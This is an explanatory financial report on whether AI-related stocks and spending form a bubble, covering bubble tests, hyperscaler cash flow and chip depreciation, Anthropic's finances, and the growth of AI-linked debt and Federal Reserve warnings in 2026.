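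*Are cryptocurrencies real financial bubbles?* (Bianchetti, Ricci and Scaringi, 2017) combined this formula with another test and found signs of a Bitcoin bubble in mid-December 2017, before the crash. But the paper's first version is dated 23 December, several days after the peak. The formula has seven adjustable numbers, so it can also fit many price charts that don't end in a crash, and the result can change with the period researchers choose.

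Wang and Chen propose a test for AI shares but don't run it. They conclude from a review of other research that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics".

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, did run a test, using daily prices for twelve large technology and chip companies. They used a simpler equation:

price today = μ + δ × price yesterday + recent changes + noise

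If δ is 1, the price wanders with no tendency to accelerate, and if δ is above 1, the price tends to rise faster the higher it gets. Older versions of the test assume that daily price swings stay the same size, so a turbulent period can be misidentified as a bubble. An older version found bubbles in eleven of the twelve companies in 2022–2026. Sarkar and Wells allowed the swings to vary and found bubbles in six: Nvidia, Alphabet, Broadcom, Palantir, Micron and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Only those in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron were still going when their data ended in 2026. They found no bubble in the Nasdaq index since 2020, although the same method detected one from April 1995 to September 2000.

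The threshold gives a false alarm about 10% of the time. If the twelve companies were independent and none had a bubble, the chance of at least one false alarm would still be 72%, though six would be very unlikely. Only Micron's estimate of δ was clearly above 1 by the stricter 95% standard.

Such a "bubble" may have little to do with value. Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's from November 2023 to September 2024, when its price stopped accelerating. The price later rose again, and in March 2026 the company was worth $4.49 trillion, more than at any time during the bubble.

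Good news about a technology can also make prices accelerate. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated economies in which a new technology speeds up profit growth for a time and investors price it correctly. A standard bubble test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the version.

Chen and colleagues then estimated how much of the Nasdaq's rise productivity, patents and investment in information technology could explain, and tested the unexplained part for a bubble. A weak sign of one remained between December 1999 and March 2000, during the internet boom, but they found none for 2020–2025. The method could understate an AI bubble, because the bubble would fund a great deal of technology investment and the method would then count part of the bubble as justified. They acknowledge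 this and don't claim to have ruled out speculation.

### Where the measures agree and clash

| Measure | Latest reading | Around the 2000 peak |
|---|---|---|
| Dalio's indicator | Close to the 2000 level (June 2026) | 100th percentile |
| Forward price-to-earnings ratio | 19.0 (October 2026) | About 25 |
| CAPE | 41.07 (October 2026) | 43.5 |
| Corporate equity relative to GDP | Over 400% (August 2026) | 204% |
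| Net share issuance, relative to market value | 3.1%, or about 0.25% without SpaceX (November 2026) | Over 5% |
| Sarkar and Wells's test of the Nasdaq | No bubble (2020–2026) | Bubble |

Dalio, Grantham and Lamont all came to think a bubble was likely, but their opinions aren't three independent pieces of evidence, because all three compare prices with profits or past trends, and Dalio and Lamont also consider new buyers. Even so, Grantham and Lamont drew opposite conclusions from a CAPE of about 40 in January 2026, because Lamont wouldn't call the market a bubble while companies were still buying back their shares.

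The price tests look for accelerating prices, so they could miss a market that had climbed steadily to twice its proper value. Their results therefore contradict CAPE less than they seem to. But the tests' results do conflict with each other for individual companies. Sarkar and Wells found no current bubble in Apple or Tesla, the two companies for which Chen and colleagues still saw warning signs after adjusting for technology.

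Most of these measures also don't cover the companies at the centre of the boom. Wang and Chen suspect that the worst excesses are in private AI developers, small application companies and speculative data-centre projects, few of which have a daily share price. According to Grantham and Chancellor, OpenAI's reported value rose from $30 billion in January 2023 to $750 billion three years later, and Anthropic's rose from $4 billion in April 2022 to $350 billion. Private investors set those values in occasional funding rounds, and anyone who thought them too high had no easy way to bet against them.

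## Company accounts: does AI revenue cover the spending?

In March 2025 Dalio predicted that the hyperscalers were "not going to make all that money" from AI. Their reports for July to September 2026, published two to three weeks after his Singapore warning, allow a first check of that prediction. Their cloud businesses were growing fast and making large profits, but three of the four biggest spenders paid out more cash than they took in.

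### Spending and cash flow

Operating cash flow is the money a business brings in after paying its running costs. Free cash flow is what remains after it has also paid for capital expenditure. In billions of dollars, the third quarter looked like this:

| Company | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure, cash | Free cash flow | Planned capital expenditure, all of 2026 | Growth in cloud revenue over a year |
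|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | about 220 | 39% |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 | 103% |
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 | 170 | 48% |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 | – |
| Total | 175.5 | 201.6 | −26.1 | 720–740 | 56% |

The plans come from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*, and most of the cash figures come from Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese review of the results. Operating cash flows for Amazon and Microsoft were calculated by adding capital expenditure to free cash flow. Meta has no growth figure because it earns money from advertising, where AI improvements lead to better-targeted ads.

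Fitzgerald puts the quarter's capital expenditure at more than $210 billion, up 84% in a year. His total is higher than the table's because it includes finance leases, under which a company pays over time for equipment it already uses. The four companies generated a combined $62 billion of free cash flow over the last twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

Older totals for 2026 differ mainly because they count different things. Totals of around $650 billion fit what these four companies planned in January. Stroukal's figure of more than $400 billion is roughly what Amazon and Alphabet alone planned by October, so it probably covers fewer companies, counts only AI spending, or dates from earlier in the boom. S&P follows six companies, these four plus Oracle and SpaceX, and expects their combined free cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027. The newest total isn't purely for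 AI, because Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

A single bad quarter can also be misleading. Alphabet's free cash flow would have been about −$0.7 billion without a $5.2 billion European Union fine and $3.2 billion of extra inventory, which it built up partly to sell its own AI chips to other companies. Meta's operating profit fell 37%, but Yicai calculates that it would have risen 11% without $9.9 billion of legal costs. By contrast, Amazon (2026) attributed its negative free cash flow over the past year mainly to a $94.8 billion increase in purchases of property and equipment, mostly for AI.

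A company pays for a data centre at the start and earns the money back over many years, so negative free cash flow doesn't prove that the investment is bad. When companies calculate profit, they spread the cost over the years they expect the equipment to last, so the result depends on a guess about its lifespan.

### How long a chip lasts

When a company buys chips for $12 billion, it deducts part of the cost from its profit each year over the period it expects to use them. This yearly deduction, called depreciation, is $4 billion if the company expects to use the chips for three years and $2 billion if it expects to use them for six.

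Suppose the chips bring in $5 billion a year after electricity and other running costs. Reported profit, in billions of dollars, then depends on both the assumed life and the real one:

| Real life of the chips | Assumed life | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Years 4–6, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 6 years | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| 6 years | 3 years | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 18 |
| 3 years | 3 years | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
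| 3 years | 6 years | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

The assumption affects when the profit appears but not the total. In the last row, the company reports a profit of $3 billion a year for two years, then finds that the chips are worthless and has to write off the $6 billion it hasn't yet deducted. Until then, its accounts look exactly like those in the first row, although the investment is worth far less. At 19 times annual profit, investors would value the business at $57 billion on the six-year assumption and $19 billion on the three-year one.

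Alphabet generally assumes that its servers and networking equipment will last six years, and that its data centres will last 7 to 40. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter. Microsoft spent about three-quarters of the quarter's capital expenditure on short-lived equipment, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

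If Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026 and 65% of it goes on equipment, depreciating that equipment over six years will eventually add about $22 billion a year to depreciation expense. Depreciating it over three years would add $43 billion. The difference is roughly 13% of Alphabet's annual operating profit, based on its latest quarter, which is significant but wouldn't cause a loss.

The larger issue is the depreciation still to come. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment but deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Its depreciation rose 49% in a year, while its capital expenditure rose 114%. Even if companies estimate chip lives honestly, this delay between spending and depreciation adds to the risk of the "earnings bubble" that Oppenheimer and Berezin warned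 about.

Six years may well be reasonable. Cloud companies can move old chips to less demanding work, and customers will rent almost anything while computing power is scarce. But if it became plentiful, customers would drop the oldest chips first, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity.

### A rough break-even test

We can estimate how much extra revenue the cloud companies need. To recover a cost over n years and earn a yearly return of r on the money, an investment has to bring in:

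yearly cash = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

A company that split $100 billion of capital expenditure as Alphabet does would spend $65 billion on equipment and $35 billion on buildings, which might last 25 years. If the equipment lasts six years, the investment must bring in about $19 billion a year after running costs to earn a 10% return.

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft together plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026. Their cloud revenue was $110 billion in the third quarter, or $440 billion a year. If 60 cents of each extra dollar of revenue remains after running costs, which is an assumption rather than a reported figure, they need:

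| Life of the equipment | Yearly cash needed per $100 billion spent | Extra yearly cloud revenue needed | Growth needed from the current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $30 billion | $295 billion | 67% |
| 4 years | $24 billion | $240 billion | 54% |
| 6 years | $19 billion | $185 billion | 42% |

Their combined cloud revenue grew 56% over the past year. Amazon expects its cloud business, AWS, to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and Microsoft expects its cloud platform, Azure, to grow 49–50% next quarter. So one more year of growth at about this pace would cover the 2026 spending if chips last six years, but probably not if they last three.

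This test somewhat overstates the cloud revenue growth the companies need, because part of the money pays for Amazon's warehouses or improves Google's search engine, which doesn't show up in cloud revenue. But it favors the companies by assuming that the new revenue lasts as long as the equipment. If only 50 cents of each extra dollar remained, the growth needed with six-year chips would rise from 42% to 50%. All three companies also plan to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks spending by the four hyperscalers could reach a trillion dollars. Revenue would then have to rise by even more the year after.

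### Anthropic and OpenAI

Much of this cloud revenue comes from AI developers, so it also matters whether they can pay. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Percentage growth normally slows as a company gets larger, but the dollar increase also fell, from nearly $7 billion to $5.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

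Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Without $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, it would have made an operating profit. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges and the cost of paying staff in shares, fell from 19% to 15%.

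The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of the business, because most of it came from Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's shares become more valuable, so does the lenders' right to them, and the accounts record that increase as a loss.

Anthropic's spending commitments are a better reason to worry. They came to $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and were mostly for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments on top of that total.

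Anthropic's near-term commitments are easier to cover. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion falls due within twelve months. Anthropic would take in about that much over the period if its revenue stopped growing immediately, and about $95 billion if its quarterly growth rate halved every quarter, from 47% to 23%, 12% and so on. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Anthropic can therefore survive a sharp slowdown for a year or two, but it needs much higher revenue to meet the later commitments.

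Investors are counting on that growth too. PitchBook's *anthropic the s 1 expected to price ai* (2026) estimates that Anthropic needs $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify a $965 billion valuation. To reach that, revenue would have to grow roughly 50–60% a year from the third-quarter rate. Anthropic is growing much faster than that now, but few companies have kept up such a pace from so large a base.

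OpenAI's finances are harder to judge because it filed its IPO prospectus confidentially. AP notes that Anthropic's rivals are also still struggling to make a profit. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services, at about 44% in the second quarter. It expects that margin to become the benchmark for pricing OpenAI's shares.

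Adding either company's revenue to the hyperscalers' can count the same dollar twice, once when a business pays Anthropic and again when Anthropic pays Amazon for computing power.

### Circular deals

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in its own customer, which then buys the supplier's products. *meet the father of claude*, a page from the investment firm inter.capital, describes one such deal from April 2026. Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, promised up to $25 billion more, of which $20 billion depends on Anthropic reaching milestones. Anthropic in turn promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years.

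Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the company's cloud services, which cost $6 billion to provide. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit, though nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. It now has $6 billion less cash and a stake in the developer. That stake may be worth a lot if the developer later finds paying customers, but if the developer fails, the cloud company has to write off the $10 billion, which turns its $4 billion profit into a $6 billion loss.

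Such stakes also make profits more volatile. Amazon's net income fell from $21.2 billion to $20.7 billion in the third quarter because the year-earlier figure had included $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic. Its operating income, which excludes those gains, rose by more than 60%. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* shows net income up 32%, but only 18% excluding its investments in OpenAI, which had reduced its profit by $3.1 billion a year earlier.

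Money invested by suppliers can't explain most of Anthropic's purchases, though. Amazon has invested or promised a total of $33 billion, a third of what Anthropic agreed to spend on AWS. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was also $33 billion. Supplier investment would be a greater concern for a developer that got most of its money that way.

### The case for and against the spending

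The best evidence that AI revenue covers the spending is that customers are buying computing power as fast as the hyperscalers can install it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said so on its earnings call, and Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. This new business is profitable even after depreciation. AWS's operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year, and Google Cloud's operating margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2%. Dalio's prediction from March 2025 looks wrong so far, at least in cloud computing.

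Customers have also signed contracts for years ahead, whereas the railway builders of the 1870s and the telecoms companies of the 1990s often built first and hoped that customers would come. The backlog, or contracted revenue still to come, was $578 billion at AWS, $561 billion at Google Cloud and $677 billion across Microsoft's commercial business, about $1.8 trillion in total. Google expects 55% of its backlog to become revenue within two years.

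But the value of these contracts depends on whether customers can pay. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, SpaceX's AI business and other computing suppliers. That equals about a fifth of the three hyperscalers' backlog, and Anthropic made an operating loss last quarter. Anthropic must pay the $44.9 billion it owes Microsoft by 2033 whether or not it uses the computing power, but if it ran short of money, Microsoft might still have to renegotiate.

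AI could also damage the older businesses that pay for the buildout. Alphabet's search revenue grew 12%, down from 19% in the first quarter, even though the number of searches grew at its fastest rate in five years. Alphabet admitted that AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, earns less from advertising, according to 张 in *豪赌AI烧穿现金牛，这次，市场不再“奖励烧钱”！*. The quarterly cost of AI research shared across the company also rose by $3.2 billion over the year, offsetting more than 40% of the increase in Google Cloud's profit. Cloud profits alone therefore overstate how much AI has benefited Alphabet so far.

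If demand disappointed, the hyperscalers would find it harder than a few years ago to stop building and restore their free cash flow within months, which weakens one possible defense of their spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. The total is about six years of its operating cash flow at the rate of the past twelve months.

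## Debt behind the AI buildout

Until 2026, hyperscalers paid for most of their data centres with their own cash. Lenders now fund a growing share. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt that year for what the Federal Reserve calls advanced computing, about five times the total for all of 2023. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes these figures from the Fed's November Financial Stability Report, a twice-yearly review of risks to the financial system.

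Borrowing matters more to Dalio's theory than anything else in the companies' accounts, because companies must make fixed payments to lenders but not to shareholders.

### How much companies have borrowed

Morgan Stanley expected AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026, according to a headline linked in Tan's article on Dalio. Austin Globe's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling* gives the bank's June forecast as more than $570 billion. If that was more than double the 2025 total, companies issued less than $285 billion that year. Moody's Analytics counted all bonds from technology companies and found a similar total of nearly $300 billion in 2025, including a record $108.7 billion in the last quarter, according to Fortune's *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*.

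The 2026 totals soon reached the forecast. 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted $489 billion by late July. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the latest counts, a market estimate of $599 billion and the Fed's $680 billion. Tianfeng Securities, a Chinese broker, and Bloomberg counted only bonds. 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元* (2026) reported Tianfeng's count, and Wallstreetcn relayed Bloomberg's figures on how AI has affected global bond sales.

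| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics | Technology companies' bonds | 2025 | Nearly $300 billion |
| Tianfeng Securities | Bonds from five cloud companies | 2026, to 8 October | $229 billion |
| Bloomberg | Bonds from cloud companies and data-centre developers | 2026, to late October | $368 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | All AI-related debt | 2026, to July | $489 billion |
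| Market estimate | All AI-related debt | 2026, reported in November | $599 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Advanced-computing debt | 2026, to October | Over $680 billion |

The totals differ because AI debt has no agreed definition. The Fed includes bonds that only large institutions may buy, but leaves out loans and notes that a borrower negotiates privately with a few lenders, so even the highest figure in the table is incomplete. Goldman put private-market data-centre deals between the start of 2025 and July 2026 at almost $200 billion.

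The five cloud companies in Tianfeng's count sold no more than $50 billion of bonds a year from 2018 to 2024. EconoTimes puts the 2026 figure for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $228–296 billion. Even the top of that range is less than half of the Fed's total, so well over $300 billion came from other borrowers, such as data-centre developers, chipmakers and smaller cloud companies.

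Goldman's July count has a similar split. About 40% of its $489 billion, or $196 billion, came directly from the large cloud companies. *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* (Prior, 2026) puts bond sales by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at roughly $194 billion by early August, which is close to Goldman's figure. The figures for individual companies are less reliable. 中财网 gives $53 billion for Amazon, $25 billion for Oracle and $20 billion for Alphabet, which would leave almost $100 billion for Meta and Microsoft. That seems too high, and some of these company figures probably leave out part of the year's sales.

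AI companies still account for a small share of the world's bond sales. Bloomberg's figure for them, $368 billion, is under 6% of the $6.61 trillion of bonds that companies, banks and governments had sold by late October. But it makes up about a third of the increase over 2025, which investors have to find new money for.

### Bonds that the whole company stands behind

The simplest way to borrow is to sell ordinary company bonds. In an extreme example from February 2026, Google issued a bond that it doesn't have to repay for 100 years (Ma, 2026). Google can use all of its income to repay the bond, so buyers don't need any particular data centre to succeed.

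Bondholders take a risk on interest rates, because the bond's price will fall if yields rise, while Alphabet goes on paying the same interest. Borrowing at a fixed rate protects a company from the danger Dalio describes, because higher rates only hurt it when it needs a new loan. But companies in a building boom keep needing new loans. By August, Alphabet was preparing another bond sale of $25 billion.

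Oracle uses the same kind of debt with much less room for error. Its long-term debt rose from $96 billion to $149 billion in about a year, 中财网 reported in July, and it had only $31.3 billion in cash. Each extra percentage point of interest on that debt would eventually cost Oracle about $1.5 billion a year. The rating agency S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB−, the lowest that counts as investment grade, meaning fairly safe. One more cut would make its bonds high-yield, or "junk". Many funds aren't allowed to hold junk bonds, so some would have to sell whatever they thought of Oracle's prospects. Dalio has in mind the same kind of forced selling, but of shares.

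### Special-purpose vehicles and long leases

A company can take on less debt for a data centre by letting someone else own it. In October 2025, Meta and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital formed a joint venture for Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana with an expected cost of about $27 billion. The funds took 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%. A special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this project, borrowed about $27 billion by selling bonds that mature in 2049. Pimco, a large bond investor, bought most of them. Meta rents the campus, and its rent pays the bondholders.

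Meta's first lease lasts only four years, though Meta can renew it, while the bonds run for more than 20. To reassure the bondholders, Meta gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay if it leaves within the first 16 years and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount. The guarantee is capped, and the investors would bear any loss beyond the cap.

The bonds pay 6.58%, roughly a percentage point more than Meta would have paid on its own bonds at the time. On $27 billion, that difference is about $270 million a year, which Meta in effect pays through its rent. In return, Meta is free to leave and has less debt on its balance sheet. The arrangement isn't necessarily deceptive, since Blue Owl's investors knowingly took on part of the risk and expect a return for it. But Meta's reported debt doesn't include a promise that could cost the company billions in a bad year.

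### Private credit, chips and rent

Private credit funds lend directly to companies and usually keep the loans instead of selling them on. They charge more than the bond market, but they can agree a loan quickly and tailor it to an unusual borrower. In May 2024 a group led by the investment firm Blackstone lent $7.5 billion to CoreWeave, a "neocloud" that rents out computing power for AI. Unlike Amazon, CoreWeave has no large older business to help repay the debt. Such loans have no daily public price, so losses may stay hidden until the borrower misses a payment or a fund needs to sell.

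CoreWeave also helped pioneer loans secured on chips. In 2023 it borrowed $2.3 billion, with its Nvidia chips as collateral, from lenders led by Blackstone and another investment firm, Magnetar. If CoreWeave didn't pay, the lenders could take the chips. Chips lose value much faster than buildings, though, so the lenders need their money back quickly. Suppose chips cost $1 billion, the lender puts up 80% of that, and the chips lose 35% of their value every year:

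| End of year | Value of the chips | Still owed on a five-year loan | Still owed on a three-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000 million | $800 million | $800 million |
| 1 | $650 million | $640 million | $533 million |
| 2 | $423 million | $480 million | $267 million |
| 3 | $275 million | $320 million | none |
| 4 | $179 million | $160 million | none |

If the loans are repaid in equal yearly amounts, the chips are always worth enough to cover the balance on the three-year loan, but not the balance on the five-year loan in the second and third years. A lender can accept that shortfall if a reliable customer has already signed a contract to rent the chips.

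Some chipmakers also guarantee that their chips will keep a certain value, according to Yicai's account of the Fed review. If the maker in this example guaranteed a value of $480 million after two years, it would owe $57 million. If the chips lost 60% of their value a year instead, they would be worth only $160 million and the maker would owe $320 million. Used chips would most likely become that cheap in a glut, so the maker would owe the most when its new chips were also hard to sell.

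Companies can also borrow against rent. In 2018, the developer Vantage Data Centers sold about $1.1 billion of notes backed by the rent from its data centres. Such notes usually come in slices, with the rent going first to the owners of the safest slice. Owners of the riskier slices collect higher interest but take losses earlier. The arrangement works well with many tenants on long leases, but would work less well if most of them rented space for the same reason and wanted to leave in the same year.

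### A $10 billion data centre

Developers like to borrow heavily because debt can raise the return on their own money. Suppose a developer builds a data centre for $10 billion and borrows $8 billion of it at 6%, so interest is $480 million a year. If the rent after running costs is $800 million a year, the owners keep $320 million, a 16% return on the $2 billion they put in. Without debt, they would have put in all $10 billion and earned 8%.

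Developers often build with a loan that lasts only a few years and plan to replace it once the tenant has moved in. If the new loan costs 8%, interest rises to $640 million. The rent stays the same, so the owners keep $160 million, half as much as before. They now earn 8% on their money, the same rate as the lenders, who get paid first.

Higher rates also make the building less valuable. A buyer who requires 8% a year will pay $10 billion for $800 million of rent, because $800 million is 8% of $10 billion. A buyer who requires 10% will pay only $8 billion. If new lenders still insist on lending no more than 80% of the value, the owners have to find the difference themselves:

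| What happens | Yearly rent | Return buyers require | Value | Largest new loan | Cash the owners must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $800 million | 8% | $10.0 billion | $8.0 billion | none |
| Rates rise a little | $800 million | 9% | $8.9 billion | $7.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Rates rise more | $800 million | 10% | $8.0 billion | $6.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Rent falls by a quarter | $600 million | 8% | $7.5 billion | $6.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
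| Rent falls and rates rise | $600 million | 10% | $6.0 billion | $4.8 billion | $3.2 billion |

When the value falls by 25%, to $7.5 billion, the centre is worth less than its $8 billion debt. The owners would have to put in another $2 billion, as much as they first invested, to keep a building in which they have no equity left, so many would rather hand it to the lenders.

A fall in value doesn't cause these problems immediately. If the loan has eight years left at 6%, the interest is $480 million a year, which even the lower rent of $600 million covers, and the owners can wait in the hope that demand recovers. If they had to refinance at 8%, the interest would rise to $640 million, more than the rent. Borrowers are in danger when demand is weak and their loans come due soon, and the totals for AI debt don't show how many are in that position.

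### Three trillion dollars of promises

The Fed also examined what Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had promised to pay, apart from their borrowing. Together they had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that hadn't started yet and made more than $2 trillion of other commitments, mostly residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. By comparison, their ordinary debt was about $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that their debt had passed $800 billion by the middle of 2026, while Fed governor Michael Barr expected it to do so before the end of the year.

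The promises have also grown faster than the debt, as Barr pointed out in Milan on 16 November (EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026)). Barr's *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026) was his fourth speech in a year to focus entirely on AI. Moody's Ratings counted $662 billion of leases not yet started at the five largest American hyperscalers at the end of 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). The Fed's figure for mid-2026 was at least 50% higher, though it covers seven companies.

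Adding the $3 trillion to the $800 billion would overstate the debt. The Fed gives the promises at their full future value, without discounting them. If a company owes $1 trillion of rent in equal amounts over 15 years, it could cover the rent by setting aside about $650 billion now at 6% interest, and it gets the use of the building in return. A guarantee may never cost anything. Barr described the sum as a "potential maximum".

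Still, the comparison with a full-price debt total is less misleading than ignoring the promises. American accounting rules generally require companies to record a long lease as a liability once it starts, so much of the $1 trillion will move onto balance sheets over the next few years even if companies sign no more leases. The Fed's figures may also be out of date, because they run only to the end of June.

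### What lenders charge for the risk

Lenders had become more cautious by late October. Wallstreetcn reported that data-centre developers were paying up to 7.2% on investment-grade bonds for their projects. At that rate, interest on the loan in the example would be $576 million a year instead of $480 million. Part of the increase came from government bond yields, which affect rates for all borrowers, and part from doubts about AI.

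Investors sold CoreWeave's bonds heavily earlier that month because they worried about the company's growing debt, and the selling unsettled the market for other borrowers' bonds. CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* (2026) blamed the same worries for the fall in technology shares on 16 October.

Insurance against a default by Meta or Oracle also became much more expensive. Investors buy this insurance through credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a company fails to pay its debts. The price gives a rough idea of how likely a default is:

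yearly chance of default ≈ yearly cost of protection / share of the loan that lenders would lose

If insuring a loan against default costs 1.5% of the loan each year and lenders would lose 60% in a default, the implied chance of default is about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. This estimate is usually too high because sellers of the insurance want a profit. The price can also jump when banks that have lent heavily to a company buy insurance to limit their risk. So a sharp rise in the cost of insuring Meta's debt doesn't mean that many people expect the company to go bankrupt.

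The rest of the bond market was calm. According to Yicai, the Fed found that the extra yield investors demand over government bonds had barely changed for investment-grade companies and had risen only slightly for junk bonds. The extra yield was still below its long-run median. That looks reassuring, since lenders were wary of particular AI borrowers rather than companies in general, but it also means that most lenders were getting little compensation for the risk that the trouble would spread.

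In January 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin that describes share prices as having run far ahead of prices in the debt market. Both sets of prices could be right, because uncertainty can raise the value of a company's shares, as it does with options, while making its debt riskier.

### Who would bear the losses

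The data centre's $8 billion of debt might be split into a safe slice of $6 billion and a risky slice of $2 billion. If the lenders have to sell the building for $7.5 billion, the owners lose all their money, the holders of the risky slice lose a quarter of theirs, and the holders of the safe slice lose nothing. If it sells for $5 billion, the holders of the risky slice lose everything and the holders of the safe slice lose a sixth. So the effect on the financial system depends a great deal on who holds which slice.

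The Fed found that the risky slices of the debt are held by high-yield bond funds, life insurers, other private lenders and business development companies. Business development companies are American funds that lend to smaller businesses and often sell their shares to ordinary savers. Pension funds are also exposed, as direct lenders and through the funds they invest in.

Some of these investors were already under pressure. According to Yicai's account of the Fed report, the prices of business development companies had recently fallen, and investors were taking more money out of such funds than they were putting in. Funds were also limiting withdrawals. A limit prevents the forced sales that Dalio fears, but it traps savers who may need their money. It could also make investors in other funds rush to withdraw before those funds impose limits too.

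The largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and electricity companies. Most of these borrowers are far safer than CoreWeave. If a tenth of the exposure defaulted and the banks lost 40% of that amount, they would lose about $40 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks all stayed above their minimum capital after more than $550 billion of hypothetical losses, so the Fed still calls the banking system sound.

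Banks could suffer more than this sum suggests if many investors got into trouble at the same time. A bank may lend to the developer of a data centre, to a private credit fund that also lends to that developer, and to the electricity company that built a power station for the site. All three loans depend on someone continuing to rent the data centre, even though the borrowers are in different industries.

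For most savers, the debt is a much smaller danger than the shares. A pension fund with 3% of its money in risky data-centre debt would lose 1% of its money if that debt lost a third of its value. A 40% fall in the shares of AI-related companies would take about 18% off the S&P 500. The debt does its harm indirectly, by forcing people to sell or build less at a bad time. Barr worries that hidden risks would make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". When investors can't tell which funds hold the bad loans, they may withdraw money from all of them.

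A sudden stop in lending could also hurt people who own no AI investments, because construction firms and chip factories would lose orders. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, published in June, compared the AI boom with earlier investment booms that ended by "inducing economy-wide recessions" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The BIS expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend a total of more than $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026, more than their earnings and free cash flow could support.

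### How official opinion has changed

Officials were much less worried at the beginning of the year. The BIS bulletin judged in January that the risks to financial stability appeared moderate, although it expected private credit's role to grow rapidly. In February, the Fed's staff economists worried more about share prices than about technology companies' debt, according to Ma. By June, the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* counted the sustainability of AI investment among the main pressure points in the world economy. Shaping Tomorrow lists the International Monetary Fund, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England among the institutions that began flagging hidden AI borrowing between February and May.

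The Fed's November report was the first of its recent reviews to include a section on data-centre debt. The closest thing a year earlier was a discussion of AI in automated trading. Fed chair Kevin Warsh said on 16 November that staff had started to model how different outcomes for AI, from a growth boom to a disappointment, would affect the economy.

People in the markets have also become more concerned about AI. In September and October, the New York Fed asked 23 contacts at banks, funds and advisory firms about the most important possible shocks over the next 12 to 18 months. Twenty of them (87%) named AI, compared with 10 out of 20 in the spring. The sample is tiny, and many of the answers must have come in while technology shares were falling. The answers also covered risks other than debt, including high share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks.

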